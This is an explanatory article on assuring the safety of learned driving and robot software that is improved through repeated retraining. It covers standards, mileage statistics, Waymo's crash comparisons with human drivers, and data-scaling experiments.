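# Assuring the safety of self-driving cars and robots developed by scaling and retraining

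## How driving and robot software is built by scaling and retraining

A self-driving car or a general-purpose robot depends on software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movement. For two decades, engineers wrote much of the decision-making part of that software as rules. Developers now train more and more of it instead. They gather large datasets, train a general model on them, deploy it, and respond to failures by adding data and retraining. This scale-and-retrain development produces a series of releases, each a fixed version of the software and model as it runs in vehicles or robots. Assurance means justified confidence that such a system meets its safety requirements, and also the work of obtaining that confidence. Established assurance methods developed around software that people write line by line.

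The confidence a release needs depends on how much of the driving it takes over, and where. ISO, the international standards body, and SAE, a society of automotive engineers, jointly publish a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does all the driving and reaches a safe stop without human help, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its maker designed it for. A Level 5 system has no such restriction. Engineers call a system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system (ADS).

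Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs robotaxis at Level 4. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), Waymo opened its Austin service in 2025 inside a geofenced area and expanded the area as it collected operating data. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive a car to a chosen destination, but the driver remains responsible and must be ready to intervene. The industry calls such products "L2++", a label that is not part of the official scale.

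A clean record under supervision is evidence about the car and its supervisor together. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that human supervisors may help a car through situations that a driverless car would have to handle alone. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but the company is right that supervised miles cannot simply count as driverless ones.

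### Collecting data and learning to imitate

Waymo's cars gather data as they carry passengers. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human driving, but by the end of 2025, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its driverless mileage far exceeded its manual mileage. Robot developers had no such fleet, so they had people steer robot arms remotely through tasks such as folding a shirt while the robot logged its camera images and joint positions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the growth of these datasets from about 130,000 episodes for RT-1, an early robot model from Google, to about 10,000 hours for π0, the first general model from the company Physical Intelligence. A later model in the same series used tens of thousands of hours. Most such systems are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which developers build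 by taking a model already trained on web images and text and training it further to output actions.

Training usually starts with imitation. Engineers call the model a policy and write it as π. It receives an observation o (images, speed or joint positions, perhaps an instruction) and outputs an action a. Imitation learning adjusts the policy to maximise the average of log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs of observation and action, which makes the demonstrator's choices as probable as possible.

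That objective rewards only resemblance to the recorded behavior. Rare situations hardly appear in the recordings, and Nebot and Berrio Perez add that people handle them inconsistently. Errors also compound. A car that drifts slightly from the path a human would have taken sees a view that is scarce in its training data, responds a little worse, and drifts further. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this process ends in off-route driving or collisions. Having the policy imitate its own experience doesn't solve the problem, because a policy that copies what it did before learns to keep making the same mistakes, as Physical Intelligence explains in a post on its training method.

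### Reinforcement learning and human correction

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward rather than to imitate examples. The policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to higher total reward more likely. Waymo does this in simulation, where collisions cause no real harm. Its Simulator generates traffic that reacts to the car, and a separate model, the Critic, rates the driving.

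*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, a method Physical Intelligence used to retrain real robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Each time step scores minus one, except the last, which scores zero after a success and incurs a large penalty after a failure. A second network, the value function, learns from these scores to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. An action has a positive advantage if it leaves the robot better off than the value function predicted. The policy, which chooses the robot's actions, then trains on both good and bad attempts, with a text tag marking each action as positive or negative. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive tag. Human operators also correct the robot during some attempts, and the training procedure tags all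 their actions as positive, although the developers acknowledge that operators are not always right.

RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90 per cent on every task except the most varied laundry task. The team improved and evaluated the policy in the same setting, so these figures only measure performance on tasks it had practised in a familiar place.

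The benefit of reinforcement learning for driving is less clear. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect it to make driving policies safer than human drivers, because it optimises for safety directly and lets policies practise on synthetic emergencies. They give no measurements to support this, and they concede that reward design and simulator fidelity limit the gains. In a survey of published research, Guan and colleagues found reinforcement learning less dominant than imitation learning and most useful as a supplement to it.

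### Release, failure and retraining

After release, Waymo's Critic goes through the driving logs and flags poor behaviour. Engineers generate better alternatives to what the car did, automatic tools label the data, and the model is retrained. The Critic then checks the fix in simulation, and Waymo deploys the new version only after using its safety framework to confirm the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo (2025) has published the criteria for that judgment.

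Waymo simulates events that are too rare to collect on the road. In a post on its World Model, which generates simulated driving, Waymo (2026) showed a simulation that begins with a recording of a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and continues with synthetic camera and lidar images. Text prompts can also change the weather or time of day in a recorded scene, so one recorded encounter can supply many training and test cases.

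The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from a single Waymo Foundation Model, so the Critic may well have the same blind spots as the Driver. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic the Driver would risk "grading its own homework", but neither of the company's two long posts on its methods reports how often the Critic misses something that a human reviewer would catch. Waymo first trains a large "teacher" model, then distils it into a smaller "student" that can run in real time. The student runs in the car, so it is the model that needs testing.

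Physical Intelligence runs a similar cycle with its customers. On its page about live deployments (Physical Intelligence, 2026), the warehouse robotics firm Ultra reports 96.4 per cent autonomy over a full shift of packing orders. Remote staff handle the rest, and their interventions become data for the next model. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, reports that interventions per load halved once Weave's data was included in the model's initial training. Both figures come from Physical Intelligence's partners, and the page promotes its product.

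The company went further with its next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), training it on failed attempts and on recordings from the evaluation of earlier models, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. In use, the operator prompts the model for top quality and no mistakes. When the team left out the evaluation recordings, performance dropped on every task in the comparison. Training on these recordings is sensible, but it makes assurance harder, because once a trial's recordings are in the training set, that trial can no longer show how the model copes with something new. The team did keep recordings from its generalisation tests out of training.

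Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has also let outside users in a beta programme upload data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. The original developer is therefore no longer the only party producing releases.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

The older way to build a driving system is as a pipeline of modules. One module locates the car on a map, another detects objects, another predicts where they will go, another plans a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can test and replace each module separately, but problems can arise when one module passes information to the next. A detector may score well on its own measure and still discard detail that the planner needs.

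Training an end-to-end model adjusts every stage together, from sensor input to a planned path or control commands, using errors in the final driving. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla switched to this approach in 2024, when version 12 of its software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network.

The two labels overlap in practice. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if its parts learn together towards the final driving behaviour, and many such systems still produce maps, detected objects or predicted movements. Waymo's design combines the two approaches. Training signals pass through the whole model, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road features. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer is a runtime guard, a component that can override the model's proposed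 action during operation.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued for the guard in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." But Waymo describes the guard as AI-based too, so part of the checking also depends on learned behaviour. Assurance depends less on what a design is called than on which of its intermediate results an engineer can inspect and constrain.

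### What conventional safety engineering relies on

The baseline standard for electronic systems in production cars is ISO 26262, currently in its 2018 edition. Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by severity, by how often the car is in the relevant situation, and by how well a driver could control the outcome. These ratings determine an integrity level, and higher levels require stricter work. For software, the standard requires written safety requirements, verification of each unit and tests of the integrated whole, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds to this list a traceable mapping from requirements to tests.

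Suppose the brakes are required to engage within a set time after a warning signal. A specific piece of code implements this requirement, and a specific test runs that code. If the test fails, an engineer can find the fault, change a few lines, and work out which other functions depend on those lines.

Learned behaviour breaks this chain at the start, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like in camera pixels, or of every situation in which a car should yield. A dataset of examples stands in for the missing requirement, so a tester can check the examples but has no full statement of correct behaviour to test against.

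Engineers also have to fix faults differently. If a robot mishandles T-shirts with the collar facing down, its trained network has no line of code for that case that they can correct. Training on new examples alters weights that also affect unrelated behaviour, and engineers have no dependency list to show which old tests to repeat. There is also no general guarantee that a small change in the data will cause only a small change in behaviour.

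In their robot experiments, Amin and colleagues restarted each round of training from the original pre-trained model, because continuing from the previous round's version risked letting the policy drift. In box assembly, the first round raised the success rate but lowered the number of boxes finished per hour, which then doubled in the second round. An unchanged model can also be brittle. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLA models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

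Retraining can still fix specific mistakes. Amin and colleagues targeted a starting position from which the policy often folded a shirt wrongly, and two rounds of retraining, with 600 attempts in each, raised the success rate to 97 per cent. That is a strong result for folding laundry, but the policy still failed three times in a hundred from that one position, and the experiment does not show how the retraining affected the rest of the robot's behaviour.

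### Faults and limitations

ISO 26262 is also limited to faults, whether or not a system uses machine learning. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) summarises the standard's scope as random hardware faults and systematic software failures. Examples are a memory chip that corrupts a value and a programming error that sends the wrong braking command.

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. For example, its camera may work perfectly but its detector may never have learned to recognise an overturned lorry, or the car may drive past a stopped school bus. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these hazards. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These can lie in the specification, where the designers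 failed to say what the vehicle should do, or in performance, where a part does its job but not well enough. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. A car needs protection from both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies, and most of the failures that retraining addresses are of the second kind.

Neither standard had trained models as its main subject. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) states that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the distinctive features of machine-learned software. ISO has added a specification, ISO/PAS 8800, that adapts both standards to AI components.

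### Rare failures and changing releases

The loop handles everyday errors comparatively easily, because they recur often enough for developers to find them, train on them and measure the improvement. Serious failures are harder because driving risk has a heavy tail, meaning that many kinds of event, each very rare, together make up much of the danger. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. At three million miles a week, a release that stays on the road for two months covers about 26 million miles. If some type of serious crash happened once in every 100 million miles on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 77 per cent, so a release can be retired before its worst failures have appeared.

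Adding up the miles of successive releases gives a longer record, but those miles come from different systems, as Waymo's 200 million driverless miles do. Each retraining may remove old failures but also introduce a regression, a failure in a case that the earlier release handled correctly. Developers will never have enough evidence if they discard it at every release, but to keep it they need a reason to believe that it still applies. They have to defend that reason in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

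## Road miles and crash records

The most direct evidence of a release's safety is its driving record, which does not depend on a simulator or a theory of how the model works. But a record with no deaths can come from a safe system or from a dangerous one that has not driven far enough to cause one.

### How many miles bound a rare event

Suppose an event happens at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without the event is then e^(−λn). By convention, statisticians reject any value of λ that would produce this record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. With 95 per cent confidence, a million miles without the event rule out any rate above about three per million miles.

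*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The report treated each mile as a trial with probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109 of passing without a death. Driving n miles without a death then gives confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ that the cars' death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). For C = 0.95, n is 275 million miles, the same as the 3/n rule gives. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

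That mileage is enough only if nobody dies. To estimate a fatality rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Testing whether a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes 5 billion miles, and the test would detect a real improvement of that size only half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80 per cent takes 11 billion miles. Rates of more common events can be tested with far less driving. About 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

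The benchmark also changes over time. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Its estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same six months. A developer aiming at 1.10 needs 272 million miles without a death, and one aiming at 1.02 needs 294 million.

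### What one release can show

Waymo's fleet has made the RAND figure seem easier to reach than it did in 2016, but only if every mile counts towards the same system. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the company's driving at about two million miles a week. A release that stays in service for eleven weeks would therefore gather at most 22 million miles, and only if every car ran it for the whole period. If nobody dies in those miles, the upper bound on the fatality rate is 3 divided by 22 million, or 13.6 per 100 million miles, which is about twelve times RAND's benchmark.

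The fleet has since grown. Waymo says it now drives over four million miles a week, and its published totals for March and June 2026 imply about 3.9 million. At four million miles a week, the fleet covers 44 million miles in eleven weeks. A clean record over that distance would bound the rate at 6.8 per 100 million miles, still six times the 2025 human rate. Lowering the bound to the human rate would require keeping a single release in service for 68 weeks or driving about 25 million miles a week.

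A record with no deaths could easily be misleading. At the average human rate, the 44 million miles driven in a release's eleven weeks would result in about half a death on average. A release no safer than the average driver would therefore have about a 62 per cent chance of completing that period without a death, and one three times as deadly would have about a 23 per cent chance.

### What prior confidence adds

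The 3/n rule ignores anything known about a car before it drove. Developers simulate, test and review a system before it carries passengers, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to count that work. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the miles driven. The result is a probability that the rate lies below a bound, whereas the 3/n rule gives only the probability of seeing such a record if the rate were higher.

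Writing down the prior is the hard part, because few assessors could defend a complete curve covering every possible fatality rate, and when the data include no deaths, or only one, the answer depends heavily on the curve's shape. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car meets its engineering goal. Many priors fit that belief. The method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion, and the assessor claims only that conclusion.

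Call the goal ε, the prior confidence in it θ, and the bound to be demonstrated p. If nobody has died in n miles, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and all the rest just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. For 95 per cent confidence, Bayes' theorem then requires approximately

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where 19 is the odds of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues set p at RAND's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal a hundred times lower. With θ = 0.9, the car needs 69 million clean miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With θ = 0.1 it needs 476 million.

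The result therefore depends heavily on the prior. Having 90 per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, before it has driven a mile in service, is a strong starting assumption. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on simple safety channels that use no machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. That argument fits Waymo's AI-based guard less well. The method does limit what an assessor can conclude, because no amount of driving without a death will support a bound stricter than the assessor's original goal. It also requires far more driving after a death than a method that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. With θ = 0.9 and one death on record, supporting a bound of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under that alternative.

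The level of detail in the record matters too. A safety monitor that either lets a planned path go ahead or intervenes can fail by missing a danger or by braking for nothing. If a log counts these failures together, the assessor has to guess how many of each there were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

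### When an earlier release's miles count

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to an update, in which version B replaces version A and the assessor has confidence φ that B is no more dangerous than A. Suppose A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim for A itself. If φ is 1, A's whole record counts for B, and B needs no new miles. If φ is 0.99, B needs about 19 million miles of its own. If φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million, more than A needed with no earlier version's miles to count, because the assessor no longer has any direct confidence that B meets the engineering goal.

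At four million miles a week, the whole fleet must drive for almost five weeks to make up for one percentage point of doubt about a retraining, and for about ten months to make up for twenty points. The same arithmetic applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, where φ is the confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous.

In these results, more clean miles for A reduce confidence in B beyond a certain point. A very long clean record is evidence that A is nearly perfect, and a nearly perfect A is harder for B to equal, so the assessor's small doubt about the update comes to dominate. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this by requiring a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe, with confidence φ, that B is at least as safe as A *however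 safe A turns out to be*. Confidence in B then rises steadily with A's miles, but if B has not yet driven, it approaches and never exceeds φ, the prior confidence that the change did no harm.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give an example that meets the condition, in which engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the car, so B can fail only in situations where A would also have failed. Retraining can introduce regressions, so it doesn't guarantee this. Zhao and colleagues point out that it can also change which errors the car's safety subsystem has to catch. Even if the new model drives better on its own, the monitor could therefore catch a smaller share of its errors. A developer could try to estimate φ by counting how many earlier releases passed every check and then proved more dangerous than the ones they replaced. For deaths, those earlier releases also have too few miles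 to make that comparison.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Non-fatal crashes are common enough to measure. On its Safety Impact Hub page, Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order requires from every operator of an automated driving system. Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, they divide the map into small cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven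 there.

They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the number of crashes per mile. The two rates differ substantially in national figures for 2022, which show 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

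| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals for the rates from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's crash counts, because human drivers have covered billions of miles in these cities. The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of between 79 and 85 per cent if the benchmark is right. They also imply three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. An exact Poisson interval around three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction lies between about 85 and 99 per cent.

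With only three crashes, one more or one fewer would change the headline reduction by nearly two percentage points, so its rise from 92 per cent in Waymo's earlier update to 95 per cent is weak evidence that recent releases are safer than older ones. Results for single cities rest on even less data. The table lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta because the cars have had none there. But they have driven only 8.6 million miles in the city, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the local human rate of 0.22.

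The percentages also depend on how often people crash in each place. Waymo's injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmarks differ.

Waymo's reduction in crashes relative to the benchmark varies widely by crash type. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They were in two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72, and seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was only about half for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The count includes crashes in which another driver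 ran into the Waymo. Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, but this difference is not statistically significant.

Kusano and colleagues, researchers at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary gives injury-crash reductions of 92 per cent for pedestrians, 82 per cent for cyclists, 82 per cent for motorcyclists and 96 per cent at intersections. The figures at 271 million miles are close to these. This is some evidence that the reductions persist when the software changes, since most of the later miles were driven with software that Kusano and colleagues had not assessed.

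### Insurance claims and Tesla

Unlike crash counts, liability claims roughly indicate who was to blame, because insurers pay third parties for harm that the insured driver caused. A peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re and co-written by Waymo employees (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Property damage claims were 76 per cent less frequent for the driverless cars, which had no bodily injury claims.

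A follow-up study covered 25 million miles, and Waymo reports reductions of 88 per cent in property damage claims and 92 per cent in bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent against vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, which answers the objection that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi with old cars that have poor brakes and no collision warnings. Waymo lists this study as under peer review. The claims data do not depend on police reports, so they are a useful check on the other comparison, though Waymo took part in both.

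Tesla's driverless service is much harder to assess. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Tesla, like Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, claims its technology is safer than human drivers, and that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. Under the 3/n rule, using Waymo's benchmarks for Austin's surface streets, a new service would need about 0.9 million driverless miles without an injury crash to show that it beats human drivers on injuries, and about 18 million without a serious-injury crash to show the same for serious injuries. Tesla's supervised miles cannot substitute for driverless ones, and Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating a decline in driver takeovers is no basis for a safety claim.

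### How well the comparison holds up

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, which can skew comparisons with human drivers. Weighting the benchmark by location corrects for much of this, because it compares the cars with people driving in the same neighbourhoods. The official mileage data do not allow a similar adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities has much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The comparison is good evidence of how Waymo performs on those roads, but very little evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

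Freeways are the clearest case, since Waymo leaves them out of the comparison until it has driven enough miles on them. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incursions into construction zones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a closed work zone on US Route 101 six days earlier. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so a crash count would miss the problem even if it included freeways. NHTSA's school bus investigation also began with only a news report, of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and no crash or injury on file.

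Koopman and Widen, of Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Miami's law school, object more generally to "safer than a human driver" as a test. A system can reduce total harm while shifting risk onto some group of people, or while doing particular things that would count as negligent in a human driver. Waymo has a decent answer to the first point, because injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen steeply. It can't answer the second with averages, because passing a stopped school bus is dangerous even if the car avoids crashes at intersections.

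Under-reporting of human crashes affects the comparison less than one might expect. NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury benchmark accordingly. This correction is uncertain and may not suit every city. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 82 per cent to about 74. Waymo applies no correction for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage. Missing police reports on Waymo's own crashes deserve more attention. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The total includes only three confirmed crashes, so a handful of unresolved cases could change it substantially.

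Empty trips cannot explain much of the 82 per cent reduction in Waymo's injury crashes. Robotaxis sometimes travel with nobody inside to be injured, but a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes show the same reduction.

Waymo produced this comparison and benefits from it. Outsiders can match its crashes against the federal reports because Waymo publishes the case identifiers, and NHTSA can act against an operator whose reports are inconsistent. The Los Angeles Times analyzed the federal data itself and found Waymo's crash rate per mile falling, even though the number of its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. But the mileage figures and the benchmark method are Waymo's own, and Waymo chooses which results to display. Its release notes record that in June 2025 it refocused the website on the most severe outcomes. That is reasonable,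 since severe crashes matter most, and the figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded. None of this suggests manipulation, but a benchmark built by a regulator or an insurer with no stake in the result would still be useful.

Waymo makes no claim about deaths. It includes fatal crashes in the serious-injury category and says that it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison. Even if the fleet had driven its 271.3 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its fatality rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national average. One death would raise the bound to about 1.7. The serious-injury rate is not a reliable guide to the fatality rate either. The two tend to move together among human drivers because speed, alcohol and unworn seat belts contribute to both, but a self-driving system could be excellent at preventing ordinary crashes and still have a rare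 defect that causes fatal ones.

The remaining objection is that the record pools different releases. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent. The dates support this, since the fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so well over half of the record is from the following twelve months. Waymo adds that researchers routinely group several manufacturers' products when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking, and that smaller groups would weaken the statistics. These replies are fair for judging whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far. They do not establish that the next release is safe, and Waymo uses its safety case to address that question.

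Smaller groups would still give useful statistics for some outcomes, however. In the 44 million miles of the eleven-week example, a release that matched Waymo's overall record would have about 30 injury crashes. One with double that rate would have about 60, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If a release had no serious-injury crashes in that distance, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes would be 0.07 per million miles, a third of the human benchmark. Waymo could therefore publish injury results for each major release, and these would show a broad deterioration, though only after people had been hurt. A regression confined to one rare situation, such as a closed freeway lane at night, would probably go unnoticed among the other 30 crashes.

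## Experiments on more data and further training

A developer that cannot wait for each release to drive hundreds of millions of miles could argue for its safety from the training process. If failures fall predictably as the data grow, and retraining reliably removes the failures it targets, a new release should be safer than the last one even before it carries passengers. Nebot and Berrio Perez are optimistic about this argument. They write that early evidence from the road suggests end-to-end learning can handle the long tail of rare situations, and that models trained on enough fleet data respond appropriately to construction zones and emergency vehicles without being programmed to. Other researchers have measured, mostly in simulation, how failures change as the data grow and how well retraining removes the failures it targets.

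### How prediction error falls with data

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to the amount of data or computing used to train it. The simplest form is error = βx^c, where x is the amount of data, β is a constant and c is a negative exponent, so each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Self-driving car researchers often get a better fit with error = βx^c + ε, where the constant ε is the error that would remain however much data the developer collected.

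The largest of these studies, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to take five seconds of traffic and predict how the car and the road users around it would move over the next eleven. The prediction loss fell roughly as a power law of the computing spent on training, but the curve flattened towards a floor at the highest amounts of computing. According to the fitted exponents, using ten times as much computing efficiently requires a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples. The team could not tell whether the floor reflects the unpredictability of traffic or only the limits of their dataset and inputs.

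Waymo's models received detected objects and road lines as input, whereas the model in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) works directly from camera images. The NVIDIA team trained it on ten datasets, doubling in size from 16 to 8,192 hours, and kept the training and test recordings in separate geographical areas. The model predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and the main error measure is the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions at the end of that time.

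Doubling the driving data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced that error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or by 2.6 per cent. With the largest error in the series set to 1, the fitted curve is error = 1.358x^(−0.396) + 0.543, where x is hours of driving. On this curve, a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000, and 5 per cent about 273,000. The curve levels off at 0.543, and the error at 8,192 hours is already about 0.58 on the same scale, so unlimited data would reduce it by at most about 7 per cent.

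That floor depends partly on the model. A larger image network matched the smaller network's best result using only about 3,000 hours of data. Forecasts from the curves tended to be too optimistic. Curves fitted to datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would achieve an accuracy that actually took 8,192. For turns they predicted 2,789 hours, about a third of the true requirement. Turns made up only 5.2 per cent of the data and lane keeping 91.8 per cent, so the overall average mostly reflects lane keeping. At 8,192 hours the error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping and 1.73 metres for turns.

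### When the model has to drive

These are open-loop measurements, which compare a prediction with a recording. The prediction does not affect the model's next input. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so its actions affect its later inputs.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared a model trained open-loop with one trained closed-loop in six-second simulated drives through a dense intersection in Frankfurt. When each model followed a single plan for all six seconds, the collision rate was 1.43 per cent for the open-loop model and 1.31 per cent for the closed-loop model. When they replanned every half second, the rates rose to 14.04 and 5.81 per cent. Replanning gave the models newer information, but each new plan started from a position partly produced by the model's earlier errors.

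Naumann and colleagues found a similar gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. They tested their models in a detailed simulator on two highway routes with little traffic and measured the average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area. This distance increased as the training data grew to 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre although the open-loop error kept falling. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also reports that open-loop results follow a power law but closed-loop results do not keep improving with data volume.

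Waymo's result was more encouraging. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted their models to follow a route and let each one drive 30-second simulated scenarios. The number of failed scenarios fell steadily as the amount of computing increased, again approaching a constant. They suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models that differed in many ways at once. That cannot fully explain NVIDIA's plateau, because its team also added data to a fixed design. Other differences may matter more. Waymo's model chose among 128 sampled paths at every step, while NVIDIA's produced only one. NVIDIA's model also learned from real images but drove in rendered ones, though the plateau remained when Naumann and colleagues altered the training images to narrow that gap.

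How much additional data helps also seems to depend on the planner's design. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), planners that output a single best path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. Diffusion planners, which refine random noise into a path and can represent several reasonable choices, were still improving at the largest dataset size. So a plateau in one experiment is not evidence that all driving models have reached their limit.

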